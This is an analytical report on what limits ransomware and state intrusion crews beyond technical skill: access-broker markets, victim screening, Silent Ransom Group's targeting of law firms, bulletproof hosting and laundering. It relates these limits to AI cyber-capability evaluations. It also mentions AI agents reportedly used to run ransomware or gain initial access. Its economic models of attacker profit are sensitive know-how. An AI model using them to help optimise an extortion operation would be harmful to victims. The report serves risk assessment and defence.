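# Non-technical bottlenecks in criminal and state intrusion operations

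## The steps of an intrusion and what makes one a bottleneck

An intrusion operation is an organised effort to get into someone else's computer network and gain something by it. States run these operations for espionage and sometimes for sabotage. Ransomware attacks are another kind, in which criminals use malicious software to encrypt an organisation's files and then charge for the key. Many attackers also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, and some skip the encryption and only demand money not to publish (data-theft extortion). Breaking in is one step, but a criminal crew also needs a victim able to pay, servers to work from, people who do their part, a payment and a way to spend the money.

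AI companies now test their models for skill at breaking into computers. How much that skill would increase the number of attacks, or the damage they do, depends on which steps hold attackers back today.

### One ransomware operation, from victim to cash

Many ransomware groups use a model called ransomware-as-a-service. An operator writes the malware and runs the payment portal and the leak site, where the data of victims who refuse to pay is published. Affiliates carry out the intrusions using the operator's tools and brand, and the two sides share each ransom. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studied this arrangement using more than 168,000 chat messages from Conti, one of the largest groups of its day. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked the messages in February 2022.

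An operation typically begins with an affiliate looking for a company that can pay. The affiliate may break in personally or buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, a broker named Aleksei Volkov exploited weaknesses in corporate networks and sold the access to ransomware crews, so he didn't have to deploy malware or make demands himself. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that he charged up to $1,000 for access to a network, plus a percentage of the profits. Two of his victims paid about $1.5 million between them, and his cut was more than $256,000, roughly a sixth. He had a stake in whether victims paid, because the percentage was worth far more to him than the fee.

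Once inside, the affiliate gains higher permissions, moves from machine to machine, copies out files worth threatening to publish, and runs the operator's encryption program. The operator's staff provide support. At Conti they were salaried, and their work included keeping servers running and testing the malware against antivirus products.

The next step is bargaining, and *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) describes its usual course. The victim finds a ransom note and calls in an incident-response firm. The victim can then restore its files from backups or explore paying. If it explores paying, it often hires a professional negotiator, who talks to the criminals through their portal, buys the cryptocurrency and sends it. The affiliate usually negotiates for the criminals, but Conti had a specialist. When the US State Department asked for information on five Conti members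 in 2022, one of them was a negotiator with the alias "professor". "Negotiator" can therefore mean someone working for the victim or for the criminals.

The ransom arrives in cryptocurrency and the criminals divide it at once, often by an exact percentage. In the Conti payments that Gray and colleagues could trace, the group kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%, and the affiliate took the rest. Cable and colleagues found across many groups that the affiliate's share tends to grow with the size of the ransom. Both shares are hard to spend at first, because Bitcoin's ledger is public and investigators can follow the coins. A launderer moves the money through exchanges and other services until its origin is hard to prove, and only then is it safe to spend. In February 2023, the United States and Britain sanctioned one man from Conti's circle for laundering.

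Groups divide this work differently. One Conti manager's budget covered 81 people, and his was not the only team. The Gentlemen, a newer group, has about nine named operators, according to the security company Check Point, which analyzed the group's internal chats after they leaked in 2026. Its administrator builds the ransomware, runs the portal, handles the payouts and joins attacks. He built the whole administration panel in three days with AI coding assistants. He also lets affiliates keep 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 80%, a sign that the group competes for people to carry out intrusions. KELA (2026), a threat-intelligence company, counted 328 victims that The Gentlemen claimed in the first five months of 2026, a tenth of all ransomware claims worldwide. The count suggests that a small core can support many attacks if enough affiliates want to work with it, although criminals'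 own claims are poor evidence of success.

### Where the standard models of an attack stop

Defenders commonly describe an intrusion with one of two models. The older is a seven-stage attack chain from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, call the intrusion kill chain. They had espionage in mind, and their observations of how attackers deliver malware run from 2004 to 2010. The stages are:

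1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines a remote-access program with an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in a form ready to send.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: the attacker plants a backdoor in order to stay.
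6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the attacker's server and takes instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what he came for, typically copying data out, sometimes altering data or disabling systems.

Hutchins and colleagues stress that an attacker must get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. But a necessary stage is not a bottleneck if it takes the attacker almost no money or effort.

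The other model is MITRE ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real intrusions. It sorts behaviour into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the methods). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 version for company networks. The tactics follow the rough order of an attack, from Reconnaissance through Initial Access, Persistence and Lateral Movement to Exfiltration and Impact.

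ATT&CK covers preparation before the break-in. Its second tactic, Resource Development, includes buying access from brokers and renting servers, and MITRE divides the acquisition of infrastructure alone into eight sub-techniques. ATT&CK covers the end of an operation in less detail. MITRE defines Impact, the last tactic, as the attempt to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy your systems and data". One technique under Impact, MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023), does concern money and includes ransomware extortion as an example. It has no sub-techniques, so negotiating with a victim, collecting the payment and dividing it have no entries of their own, and laundering comes up only in a note on a North Korean group. The attack chain also omits these steps. It ends with its seventh stage, inside the victim's network, before a ransomware crew has been paid.

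These tools are for network defenders, who cannot see money being laundered. MITRE has filled this gap for fraud, where banks can see the money move. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) presents a sister catalogue to ATT&CK that adds a tactic called Monetization, the conversion of stolen assets into usable funds, because ATT&CK does not cover how fraudsters extract value.

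The boundary matters for AI because evaluators have borrowed these models. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, bases its tests on both. Such tests try to estimate uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. The paper separates capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks.

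Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and cyber ranges are two common kinds of test. A CTF task is a contained security puzzle in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, called the flag. The flag might be behind a faulty web page or in an encrypted file, and finding it proves that the solver got past the protection. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a human or AI attacker must complete a multi-step intrusion. It tests planning and adaptation across many machines, whereas a CTF task often confines the solver to one machine or service.

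### Limits that are not technical

A limit is non-technical when it comes from money, people, trust, contacts, police pressure or victims' decisions, and more skill with computers would do little to lift it. An affiliate has to trust an operator to hand over the agreed share, and neither can sue the other. Someone with a large sum in traceable cryptocurrency needs to know someone who can move it. A victim with good backups may refuse to pay, however skilled the attacker was.

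Police pressure also affects the people who run these operations. In 2026, a US court sentenced Maksim Silnikau, who created and ran the Ransom Cartel operation, to 16 years in prison for attacks on at least 18 companies (ThaiCERT, *Creator of Ransom Cartel Ransomware Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison*, 2026). He had been active under aliases on Russian-language crime forums since at least 2005, and better malware does not obviously protect someone with that long a history.

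Many steps mix technical and non-technical work, persistence most of all. Persistence means keeping access to a compromised network despite restarts, password changes and searches by defenders. Hiding a backdoor is technical work, but how long it has to stay hidden depends on what the attacker wants. Sophos' *Ungentlemanly behavior*, an analysis of 15 intrusions by affiliates of The Gentlemen, found that they sometimes launched the ransomware within 24 hours of their first detected activity in the network. A crew that finishes in a day needs little persistence. The spies whom Hutchins and colleagues describe run campaigns over several years. Keeping access for that long takes programming, but also staff who keep at the job, servers that stay online and an employer willing to wait.

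### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Calling a step "the bottleneck" can mean that it takes a large share of the cost, that it caps the number of attacks, or that improving it would change the outcome most. A hypothetical crew, whose numbers are all invented, can help compare these meanings.

| Step | Spending per intrusion | Capacity, victims per month |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access | $3,000 | 40 |
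| Servers | $3,000 | 30 |
| Technical work in the network | $10,000 | 12 |
| Negotiation | $4,000 | 8 |
| Laundering | paid out of the ransom | 5 |

**Cost.** Suppose a step takes a share s of the total cost of an attack, and AI makes that step k times cheaper. The other steps still cost 1 - s and the improved one now costs s/k, so

remaining cost = 1 - s(1 - 1/k).

Google's security experts put weaponization at roughly 36% of the total cost (s = 0.36) in the attacks where Rodriguez and colleagues count it as a bottleneck. If AI halves the cost of that step, the whole attack costs 82% of what it did. If the step becomes free, the attack costs 64% of what it did, and the same budget pays for 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many attacks. Improving that step alone can't do better, because the other 64% of the cost remains. Rodriguez and colleagues call any phase a bottleneck if it needs at least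 10% of an attack's total resources. If a phase at that threshold became free, the same budget would pay for only 11% more attacks.

The formula also assigns the full cost of every step to each attack. But a group often writes its malware once and uses it on hundreds of victims, so malware makes up a far smaller share of the cost of the hundredth attack than of the first.

The invented crew spends $20,000 per intrusion, half of it on technical work, which makes technical work the cost bottleneck. If that work were free, the same budget would pay for twice as many intrusions.

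**Throughput.** Whether the crew could carry out those extra intrusions is another matter. When every attack has to pass through every step,

output = the smallest capacity in the chain.

The capacities of the steps have to be in the same unit, here victims per month. The invented launderer can move $500,000 a month. One victim in four pays, and the ransom is $400,000, so each victim brings in $100,000 on average and the launderer can handle five victims a month. The crew's output is therefore five, counting only attacks whose proceeds it can spend. Doubling the capacity for technical work from 12 to 24 would not raise output, but doubling the launderer's capacity would raise it to eight, the most that negotiation can handle.

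Real capacities are less rigid than the formula assumes. A crew can hire people or pay more for a scarce service, and Cable and colleagues note that affiliates move freely between groups. A step that limits a crew this month may just cost more by next year. The formula is most useful for steps that money cannot quickly expand, such as laundering that depends on someone the crew trusts.

**Marginal effect.** The remaining sense looks at profit:

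profit per intrusion = p × R × (1 - f) - c

where p is the chance that the victim pays, R the ransom, f the share lost to laundering and c the cost of the intrusion. For the invented crew p is 0.25, R is $400,000, f is 0.3 and c is $20,000. Takings after laundering average $70,000 and profit is $50,000. Improving each term by a tenth gives:

- p or R up by a tenth: $7,000 more profit
- f down by a tenth, from 30% to 27%: $3,000 more
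- c down by a tenth: $2,000 more

The victim's decision about whether to pay and how much is therefore the marginal bottleneck. In any profitable operation, a 1% rise in p or R increases profit more than a 1% cut in c, because the rise adds 1% of the takings after laundering, the cut saves 1% of the cost, and the takings are larger than the cost.

However, equal percentage changes are not equally easy to achieve. AI might make some technical work ten times cheaper, while p can never exceed 1 and depends on things the attacker only partly controls, such as the victim's backups. In the example, making technical work free would add $10,000 to the profit on each intrusion, as would raising the chance of payment from 25% to just under 29%. Determining which of these is easier to achieve requires evidence beyond the formula.

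So the same crew has its cost bottleneck in technical work, its throughput bottleneck in laundering and its marginal bottleneck in the victim's decision. These bottlenecks also interact. As long as the launderer can move only $500,000 a month, a better chance of payment lets the crew reach that limit with fewer intrusions but brings in no extra money.

They also depend on what is counted as a cost. The launderer's 30% averages $30,000 per intrusion, three times the price of the technical work. If that cut is counted, laundering is the cost bottleneck too. A cost study that ends at the seventh stage of the attack chain will miss this because it leaves laundering out.

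Cheaper intrusions also lower the ransom needed to break even, which isn't visible in the profit on a single large victim. To be profitable, an attack must bring in a ransom above c/(p(1 - f)), or about $114,000 for the invented crew. If the technical work were free, this threshold would fall to about $57,000, and many smaller companies would become worth attacking, provided they pay as often as large ones.

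## Choosing victims and buying access to them

A crew pays for an intrusion before it learns whether the victim will pay a ransom, so it can lose money by choosing victims badly even if every break-in succeeds. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2012) set out the economics of this problem. The model was meant for email fraud, but it applies to any attack that takes money or effort for each target.

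### What a bad choice costs

Herley calls a target viable if attacking it brings the attacker a net gain, G. Attacking any other target loses the cost of the attack, C. If a fraction d of all possible targets is viable, attacking everyone makes money only when

d > C/(G + C).

If 1% of targets are viable, for example, the gain from a success has to exceed 99 times the cost of an attack. A wealthy target is viable only if the attacker can get the money out. Herley's example is a thief who steals a banking password but cannot make a transfer that the bank won't reverse. A ransomware crew has the same problem with a rich company that has good backups and no files it would pay to keep private.

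For the invented crew from the previous section, C is $20,000. A victim that pays brings in $280,000 after laundering, so G is $260,000. The crew breaks even if about 7% of its victims pay (20,000/280,000). Suppose it could attack any of 1,000 companies, and 50 of them would pay. Attacking all 1,000 would gain $13 million from the 50 that pay and lose $19 million on the other 950.

The crew does better if it can screen its targets, even crudely. Suppose a minimum-revenue rule keeps 40 of the 50 payers and only a tenth of the other companies. The crew then attacks 135 companies, and about 30% of them pay. The table shows its total profit in this case and two variations, ignoring any limit on how many attacks its staff can carry out.

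| Companies that would pay | Cost per attack | Attack all 1,000 | Attack only those that pass the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $20,000 | -$6.0 million | +$8.5 million |
| 5 | $20,000 | -$18.6 million | -$0.95 million |
| 50 | $10,000 | +$4.0 million | +$9.85 million |

In the first row, screening turns a loss into a profit even though it rejects ten victims who would have paid. In the second, payers are so rare that the same screen is no longer good enough to produce a profit. The third row shows the effect of cheaper intrusions by setting the cost of technical work to zero. Attacking everyone then becomes profitable, but screening still earns more than twice as much.

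An attacker can rank targets from most to least promising and decide how far down the list to go. Herley shows that when viable targets become rarer, the number of victims falls faster than the number of viable targets, because each step down the list adds more failures per success and the attacker stops sooner. In one of his examples, the attacker gains nine times as much from a success as they lose from a failure. If one target in ten is viable, the attacker profits most by stopping after reaching 82% of the viable ones. If one in a hundred is viable, the figure is 34%, so a tenfold drop in the density of viable targets cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

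Learning to rank targets takes experience, which is hard to gain where viable targets are rare. An attacker needs many examples of victims who paid, and competitors have no reason to share theirs. If one attack in a thousand succeeds, an attacker has a 37% chance of no success in the first thousand, and cannot tell from those failures whether the plan is bad or just unlucky. A ransomware operator whose portal has handled hundreds of negotiations is in a much better position than a new crew with a small budget.

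Herley argues that fraudsters use an absurd story to put off sceptical people at the start. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who answers takes hours of work, and the story saves fraudsters from spending those hours on sceptics.

### Screening by revenue, sector and country

Ransomware crews can also save effort by first finding networks that are already open and then choosing among them. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) describes ransomware actors as highly opportunistic. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that they exploit exposed services and newly disclosed flaws as these appear, rather than consistently favouring one sector at a given time of year.

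Buyers then choose among the networks on offer. Brokers advertise a victim's annual revenue and use it to justify their asking price, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. Revenue gives a buyer a rough idea of the ransom a company could afford, but brokers look the figures up online, so the figures can be wrong. In Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), a survey of five crime forums in the second half of 2025, the average claimed revenue was $3.2 billion. The average was about $440 million on one of those forums, RAMP, and $58 million on another, Exploit.

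American networks are the most common in every survey of listings. They made up 31% of Rapid7's sample, and Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* found the same share in 2024. Comparitech obtained a leaked copy of RAMP's database covering late 2021 to early 2024, in which 40% of the listings that identified a country named the United States. Buyers' preference for wealthy victims could explain this, but so could the large number of networks in the United States. The listings alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

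Sector rankings are less stable. Government came first in Rapid7's sample, with 14% of listings, ahead of retail and information technology (IT). Financial services and IT had dominated a year earlier, but Rapid7 attributes the change to adding DarkForums to the sample, where many sellers offer access to government networks. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, sees a different mix among its clients. Its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* covers the second quarter of 2026, when software services accounted for 17% of cases, healthcare for 14% and professional services, which include law firms, for 13%. Coveware says attackers choose victims partly for their sensitive data, which they can use for extortion, and notes that hospitals and public bodies also tolerate little downtime.

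Organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees made up three quarters of Coveware's cases, and the median victim had 750 employees. Corsin Camichel, the founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers had moved towards small and medium-sized companies because they assumed these would pay faster. If he is right, these crews choose victims by how likely they are to pay as well as how much, as Herley's model would predict.

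Attackers can also find new victims through previous ones. Check Point found in The Gentlemen's leaked chats that the group had used data stolen from one company to attack that company's client.

### Silent Ransom Group's law firms

Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, chooses its victims by hand. Steen (2026) traces the group back to 2022 and reports a notable rise in its activity since early 2026, with US law firms disproportionately targeted. The group generally relies on data-theft extortion. In early October 2026, an unidentified person posted thousands of its messages online. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, describes the archive as running from August 2025 to September 2026 and mixing records of real extortion with boasts and abandoned plans. Chainalysis tied cryptocurrency addresses in the archive to known extortions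 by the group, but did not vouch for everything in it.

The group deliberately targeted law firms. *Cyber criminals taking “commercial approach” to attacks on law firms* (Hilborne, 2026) summarises a Check Point analysis, which found that 42 of the group's 50 most recently observed victims were law firms and that the leaked files mention an ambition to reach the world's top 100. Law firms hold their clients' secrets, so a leak harms people who can sue the firm or take their business elsewhere.

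After choosing a firm, the group chose a person there to target. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners that attackers study their profile pages on firm websites, which list direct phone numbers, email addresses and areas of practice. A caller then posed as the firm's IT staff and persuaded the partner to allow remote access. Palmer's *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (2026) reports that a second criminal worked on the computer while the caller kept the victim calm. According to Coveware, these attackers did not need to exploit a software flaw or get through the firm's firewall, and the whole attack could take place on one partner's laptop.

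This takes far more labour per victim than picking from a list of open networks. Besides using researchers, callers and negotiators, the group recruited people in the United States to enter offices. It found them through Telegram advertisements that looked like ordinary job offers. Its apparent leader estimated that one recruit in ten was usable. Some recruits took the money and disappeared, and others lost their nerve at the entrance.

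The claimed returns would easily cover such costs. Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, reports an alleged $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, or about $7.7 million each. If an attempt on one firm cost $100,000 (an invented figure) and laundering took 30% of the proceeds, the group would need about 2% of the firms it approached to pay in order to break even. The group's own records list about 50 organisations, so its claimed success rate is around half, compared with 15% among Coveware's clients who faced data-theft extortion in the second quarter of 2026. Both the total and the success rate rest on those records, which may also leave out firms where the first call failed.

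Hand selection is also limited by the small number of suitable victims. Coveware forecast that the campaign would affect most of the Am Law 100, the hundred highest-revenue American law firms, before it wound down. A group that has exhausted such a list has to find another sector with equally sensitive files and equally rich owners, and learn how to deceive people there.

### What an access broker sells

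Silent Ransom Group talks its way in. A crew that doesn't want to do this work can buy its way in from an initial access broker. A typical listing offers a way into a company's network together with a level of permission inside it. The most common ways in, in Rapid7's survey, were:

- Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, with 21% of offers
- a virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that employees use to reach the company's systems from outside, with 13%
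- RDWeb, which gives access to remote desktops through a web page, with 11%

All of them let employees work remotely, so a buyer who logs in with a stolen account can look like an employee.

Of the listings that gave a permission level, 43% offered an ordinary user account on the company's Windows network, 32% offered a domain administrator account, which gives control of the whole network, and 12.5% offered administrator rights on a single machine. A buyer with a domain administrator account can skip much of the technical work that an affiliate would otherwise do after the break-in.

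Many of the stolen logins come from infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and session data from infected computers. The data from one computer is called a log. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, took logs that criminals had shared on hacking forums and found access to the same victims for sale on Genesis Market. The median price was $5 there and $7 on a second site, Database Market. For that price, the buyer gets somebody's online accounts, which may not include a login to an employer's network. A broker who sells company access for hundreds of dollars is charging largely for finding the useful logins and checking that they work.

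Session data has made stolen logins more useful. After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a token so the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token is also logged in, without having to pass a second authentication step. Singh (2026), in *The Changing Economics of Cybercrime-as-a-Service*, reports that brokers increasingly sell these live sessions, which can survive a change of password. The sessions sell quickly because buyers can use them immediately.

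Brokers also scan the internet for exposed systems. Singh writes that access to a newly exposed service can be on sale within days.

### What access costs

Estimates of the price of access differ by a factor of more than 200. Besides Rapid7 and Cyberint, the table uses figures from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company that supplied data to Chainalysis, and from SANS, a security training organisation. All the figures are averages or ranges of asking prices, which can be higher than what buyers paid.

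| Period | Source | Price of access |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | Darkweb IQ | $1,427 on average |
| 2024 | Cyberint | mostly $500 to $3,000, occasionally above $10,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | Rapid7, three forums | just over $2,700 on average |
| 2025 | SANS | about $671 on average |
| Second half of 2025 | Rapid7, five forums | $113,275 on average |
| First quarter of 2026 | Darkweb IQ | $439 on average |

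Rapid7's average asking price for 2025, $113,275, is an outlier, at about 40 times the previous year's figure. Rapid7 attributes the jump largely to DarkForums, which the earlier survey did not cover and where asking prices were far higher than elsewhere. On RAMP, an invitation-only forum for experienced criminals, the average was about $6,400, though two users posted 79% of the listings. Rapid7 concludes that brokers have moved towards larger victims and higher prices, but the overall average is weak evidence for this because so much of the rise comes from the change in which forums were surveyed.

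Darkweb IQ's series, by contrast, shows the average price falling 69% in three years. The company attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a flood of infostealer logs, which have produced an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory". Much of the access on sale, in other words, is hard to use. Checked access with high permissions still sells at a premium, so part of the fall in the average may come from a larger share of poor listings rather than lower prices for good ones.

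Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives AI a larger role in the fall from $1,427 to $439, which it attributes to automated AI systems that gain initial access. Flashpoint observed criminals releasing these systems in the first half of 2026, but the Darkweb IQ comparison behind the figures runs from early 2023 through the first quarter of 2026, so the systems can explain at most the end of the decline.

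### From a sale to a ransom

A broker posts an offer on a forum or shows it privately to known buyers. An affiliate usually pays a fixed price, though Rapid7 found that listings on RAMP also emphasised revenue sharing. The affiliate then logs in and continues the attack described in the previous section. Brokers also buy from one another and resell, so the first buyer is not always the attacker. Singh finds that the same brokers sell access for both extortion and state espionage, and the early stages of the two often look alike.

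Chainalysis estimates that access brokers received at least $14 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, about the same as the year before. Ransomware payments came to about $820 million. By this measure, even if ransomware crews bought all of the access sold, it cost them only about 1.7% of their takings.

The percentage is only a rough guide. Some of the $14 million came from other brokers and from buyers with no interest in ransomware, so ransomware crews spent less than that on access. But many crews find their own way in, so part of the $820 million came from attacks that involved no broker. In attacks that did involve one, access takes a larger share of the ransom than the percentage indicates. Chainalysis also expects both totals to rise as it identifies more payments. Some brokers take a percentage of the ransom, as Aleksei Volkov did. If Chainalysis counts those cuts as part of the ransom,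 brokers earn more than the $14 million.

Darkweb IQ counted about 8,900 private offers in 2025. If every one had sold at the average price of $671, they would have brought in about $6 million. The rest of the $14 million total must come from more expensive access, public listings, resale, or sales that Darkweb IQ did not see.

Chainalysis also presents brokers' income as an early warning, reporting that surges typically precede increases in ransom payments and leak-site posts by roughly 30 days. For each day in 2025 when brokers' income was in the top quarter, it tracked ransom payments and leak-site posts about US victims over the next 30 days and added up the differences from an average day that year. Payments rose above normal almost immediately, and posts rose after a lull of about ten days. The 30-day figure is therefore the length of the tracking window, and both increases began well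 before the window ended.

The access just sold can't easily explain the immediate rise in payments, because a crew that buys access still has to steal the data, make its demand and negotiate, which usually takes more than a day or two. Both kinds of payment may instead rise in busy periods, or crews may spend fresh ransom money on new access. The test has limited power to distinguish these explanations, because a quarter of the year is about 91 days and the 30-day windows after those days overlap heavily. The delayed rise in leak-site posts fits better with the idea that sales lead to attacks. A surge in brokers' income may still be a useful warning for defenders, even if it doesn't cause what follows.

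### Whether access limits ransomware

In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that defences around the world are so weak that criminals have an effectively unlimited supply of potential victims. Criminals in that position keep using what works and change only when profits fall.

Lyne and MacColl cite the history of ransomware as support. When it became a major criminal business in the late 2010s, its technical elements had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. Commercial changes made it profitable. Criminals turned from individuals to organisations that could afford larger ransoms, tailored their demands to each victim, divided the work among specialists, built brands that made victims willing to negotiate, and collected payment in cryptocurrency.

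Lyne and MacColl do not expect models that can find software vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, to cause the large increase in victims that many people fear, because "access to potential victims is not a limiting factor". They cite Cl0p, a group that stole data relating to more than a thousand victims at once through a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, and then apparently struggled to manage so many. They expect AI to help more after the break-in, by sorting stolen files for material to use against the victim. In JADEPUFFER, a reported case of ransomware run by an AI agent, a human still directed the choice of targets and built the infrastructure.

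The market data mostly support them. Chainalysis reports that the number of claimed victims grew by 50% in 2025. If access had been scarce, more attacks should have pushed its price up, but the average price fell by more than two thirds over the three years that Darkweb IQ measured. The supply also looks sufficient. KELA's figures in the previous section imply about 660 claimed ransomware victims a month worldwide in early 2026, and Darkweb IQ counted 675 private offers in January 2026, roughly one for each victim. That count excludes public listings, and some crews don't need to buy access because they break in themselves.

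Much of this access required no new vulnerability. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), 44% of incidents in 2025 began with a valid account that lacked a second authentication step, and 25% began with the exploitation of a vulnerability. A crew that will accept any victim able to pay already has many ways to get in.

But a low average price is a poor guide to the cost of getting into a particular, well-defended network. A buyer can't use a $439 login to a small manufacturer to get into a large bank. Darkweb IQ's distinction between cheap, constrained listings and premium ones suggests that there are two markets and only one is oversupplied. Silent Ransom Group also spends money recruiting impostors and sending them into offices, presumably because it has not found a cheaper way into the firms it wants. Access to these firms is expensive, although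 the group got it by deceiving people and needed little technical skill.

AI vulnerability discovery could matter most for this second kind of victim. Coveware finds that large enterprises now face more targeted attacks on employees' accounts, while smaller companies are more likely to suffer from unpatched flaws and compromised remote access. A previously unknown flaw in software that large companies use would give attackers another way in. In 2025 Cl0p used one in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and personnel records, to extort hundreds of organisations. Rapid7 later saw someone on RAMP selling an exploit for an E-Business Suite flaw that Cl0p had used. If AI made such flaws easier to find, crews without Cl0p's skills could find them too.

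Lyne and MacColl could answer that these crews, like Cl0p, would have more victims than they could handle. That is a good reason to doubt that the number of extorted victims would rise in proportion to the number of open networks, but the crews might still choose different victims. A crew that can negotiate with only eight victims a month would prefer eight large companies to eight small ones. It would earn more from the same number of attacks, provided the large companies pay as readily and it can launder the larger sums. For such a crew, access to well-defended networks would be a bottleneck in the marginal sense, even though it does not limit the number of attacks.

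The case that access is plentiful is therefore strong for crews that take any available victim, but much weaker for crews that want a particular one. The premium on high-permission access to large companies would be a better test than the average price, because that premium should shrink if AI-discovered flaws were opening well-defended networks to many crews. Darkweb IQ still reported a premium in early 2026.

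## Obtaining servers, domains and accounts

Even a group that buys access to a network needs somewhere to store stolen files, a server its malware can contact for instructions, and web addresses for fake login pages. Suppliers and police can interfere with each of these.

| Item | How a supplier can refuse it | What can identify the buyer | How the crew can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (a web address) | The registrar checks identity or rejects suspicious names | Registration and payment records | The registrar suspends it, or a court orders its transfer |
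| Hosting (a rented server) | The host checks the customer or the payment | Payments, login records, the contents of the disk | The host switches it off, or police seize it |
| Relays, machines that pass traffic on to hide its origin | The provider turns away suspicious customers | The provider's logs | The owner of a hijacked device cleans it, or police seize the server controlling it |
| Mail and cloud accounts | The provider asks for a phone number or identity document | Login addresses and recovery details | The provider closes the account |
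| Code-signing certificate, which marks a program as coming from a known publisher | The issuer verifies the company | Company papers in the application | The issuer revokes it |

Losing a server, domain or account may do little harm to an operation that has already finished using it. *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023), a study by the consulting firm Interisle of fake websites that collect passwords, reports that criminals had used 34% of the phishing domains under generic endings such as .com within 48 hours of the domain's first appearance.

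Criminals often rely on ordinary suppliers for short-lived uses. Cloudflare's network served 34% of phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's 11% and Microsoft's 7%, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports of phishing. Free accounts also let phishers benefit from a hosting service's reputation. Strutt and Piscitello (2026) note in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that companies' filters tend to trust web addresses belonging to large hosting services, including the pages that phishers create there.

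### Bulletproof hosting

A leak site, or a server that controls malware in victims' networks, has to stay online longer than a phishing page. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers for these uses and ignore abuse complaints and police requests. They often don't own the data centre. A host can rent machines and blocks of internet addresses from ordinary companies, sometimes through shell firms, and rent them on to criminals at a higher price. When complaints build up, the host moves the customer to another address or supplier.

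Dutch police seized the servers of one such business, MaxiDed, in 2018, and Arman Noroozian and colleagues analysed its databases in a 2019 paper, *Platforms in Everything*. MaxiDed had become a marketplace for servers from many legitimate hosting companies, with more on offer than it could rent out. Cutting off one supplier would therefore have achieved little. But MaxiDed's profit margins were so thin that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable.

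The customers can more easily absorb a price rise. The invented crew from the first section spends $3,000 on servers per intrusion and makes a $50,000 profit. If its host doubled the price, the profit would fall by 6%, and the ransom needed to break even would rise from about $114,000 to $131,000. Pressure that bankrupts a host can leave its customers in business if another host will take them.

Governments sanctioned several hosting companies in 2025. Sanctions forbid companies in the sanctioning country to deal with a host, so the host can lose data-centre space, network connections and payment services. In February, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied the ransomware group LockBit, and within days Dutch police took 127 servers offline in Amsterdam. The European Union sanctioned the host Stark Industries in May, but the threat-intelligence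 company Recorded Future found that Stark's services had moved to a new brand by the end of that month. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July. In November it also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it described as a front to which Aeza had moved its blocks of IP addresses.

Stark and Aeza thus moved their operations to new companies within weeks or months. These moves don't show how many attacks failed or never began in the meantime. Phishing and denial-of-service attacks provide better evidence on that question because researchers can count them.

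### The end of Freenom's free domains

For years, a Dutch company called Freenom gave away domains under the country codes of Tokelau, Mali, Gabon, the Central African Republic and Equatorial Guinea, and earned money by placing advertisements on expired ones. Interisle found that these free domains made up 14% of all phishing domains worldwide. Freenom stopped registering new domains in January 2023, apparently because Meta had sued it and an investor had taken it to court in Amsterdam. The closure is a natural experiment because an outside event removed a free resource from many phishers at once.

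In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) compare the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with the closure of Freenom. If writing emails had been holding phishers back, a free tool that writes them should have caused a surge in phishing. But the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023, and the APWG's phishing count rose gradually until March, then dropped sharply after Freenom closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails is probably not the bottleneck.

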